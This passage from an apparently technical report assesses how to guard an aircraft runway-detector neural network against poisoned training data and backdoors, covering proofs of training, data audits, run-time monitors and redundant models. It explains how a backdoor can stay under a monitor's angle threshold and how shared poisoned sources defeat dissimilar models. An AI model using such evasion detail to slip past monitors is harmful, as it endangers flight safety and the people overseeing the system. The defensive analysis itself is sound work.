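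One of the listed systems handles networks of up to 11.2 million parameters, which is closer to the size of a runway detector. It proves only that the training program limited the influence of each example and added the declared random noise. Proving this takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, so 100 passes through 55,000 images would take from three weeks to a year and a half.

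*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that takes less computation and shows that a hidden model reaches a claimed score on public test inputs. According to Xia and colleagues, the main calculations take 41 to 131 seconds, regardless of training time. But a detector with a backdoor also scores well on ordinary pictures, so its supplier could honestly produce this proof.

Even a full proof of training does not show that the data were clean. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes the case of a supplier who forges the data set before committing to it. ZkAudit could narrow this gap. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), it lets an auditor request the result of a chosen calculation on the hidden data, with a proof that the result is correct. For example, an auditor could ask how many labels disagree with independently surveyed runway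 coordinates without seeing the images.

Faster alternatives require the buyer to trust another party. A protected area inside a processor can certify what ran there, but the buyer has to trust the chip's maker. Several companies can also run the same training and let a referee settle any disagreement, as in *Verde* (2025). This works if at least one company is honest, but it gives more companies access to the supplier's data.

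For off-the-shelf models, EASA accepts the supplier's own documentation for some of the learning objectives if it is sufficient. A proof would be much stronger evidence, but proofs currently cost too much to be a realistic general requirement.

### Limiting the damage in flight

A run-time monitor checks the detector's output while the aircraft is flying. It could use satellite navigation and surveyed coordinates to calculate where the runway should appear, then remove the detector's box from the display if the two positions differ by more than a set angle. The only thing it needs from the detector is the output, so the supplier does not have to disclose anything.

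The monitor limits the effect of a backdoor even if nobody knows it exists, but an attacker can still cause errors below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 degrees, the box can be wrong by about 31 metres at a distance of 3,000 metres and about 10 metres at 1,000. Many airliner runways are around 45 metres wide. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but remove more correct boxes. The monitor also loses its value if it takes the runway's position from the same falsified database as the training labels, because its reference position will then match the detector's mistake.

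When the monitor raises an alarm, a conventional backup has to take over. For the runway detector, this could be an instrument landing system or the crew looking out of the window. EASA also suggests letting users switch off a learned function that distracts them with wrong outputs. The backup adds equipment to buy, certify and maintain, and a camera would be especially useful at small airfields that have no landing aids. An attacker who only wants to disable the detector can still do so by triggering the alarm. EASA accepts a monitor with a backup as protection against gaps in learning assurance, but not against gaps in information security.

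Dissimilar models are separately developed detectors whose outputs a monitor compares. If each is wrong in one picture out of 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only one out of 10,000. EASA expects developers to confirm that components meant to be independent have uncorrelated errors. Test pictures can show this for ordinary errors but not for a backdoor that both detectors share, because no test picture contains the trigger. The detectors will look independent until someone displays the trigger.

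Having two teams build separate models does not protect against poison in material that both models use. The teams may write different code and choose different networks, but still buy images from the same company, calculate labels from the same coordinates or start from the same pretrained weights. Splitting the five LARD image sources between the teams would not be enough, because all five use the same scenario files and runway database.

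Comparing the two manifests would reveal any file that both teams used, because its fingerprint would appear in both. A photograph that one team had saved in a different format would have a different fingerprint, so engineers also need the provenance records. Suppliers' secrecy is a particular problem because two suppliers who refuse to name their sources may have unknowingly bought the same poisoned images, leaving the aircraft manufacturer with two detectors that fail together.
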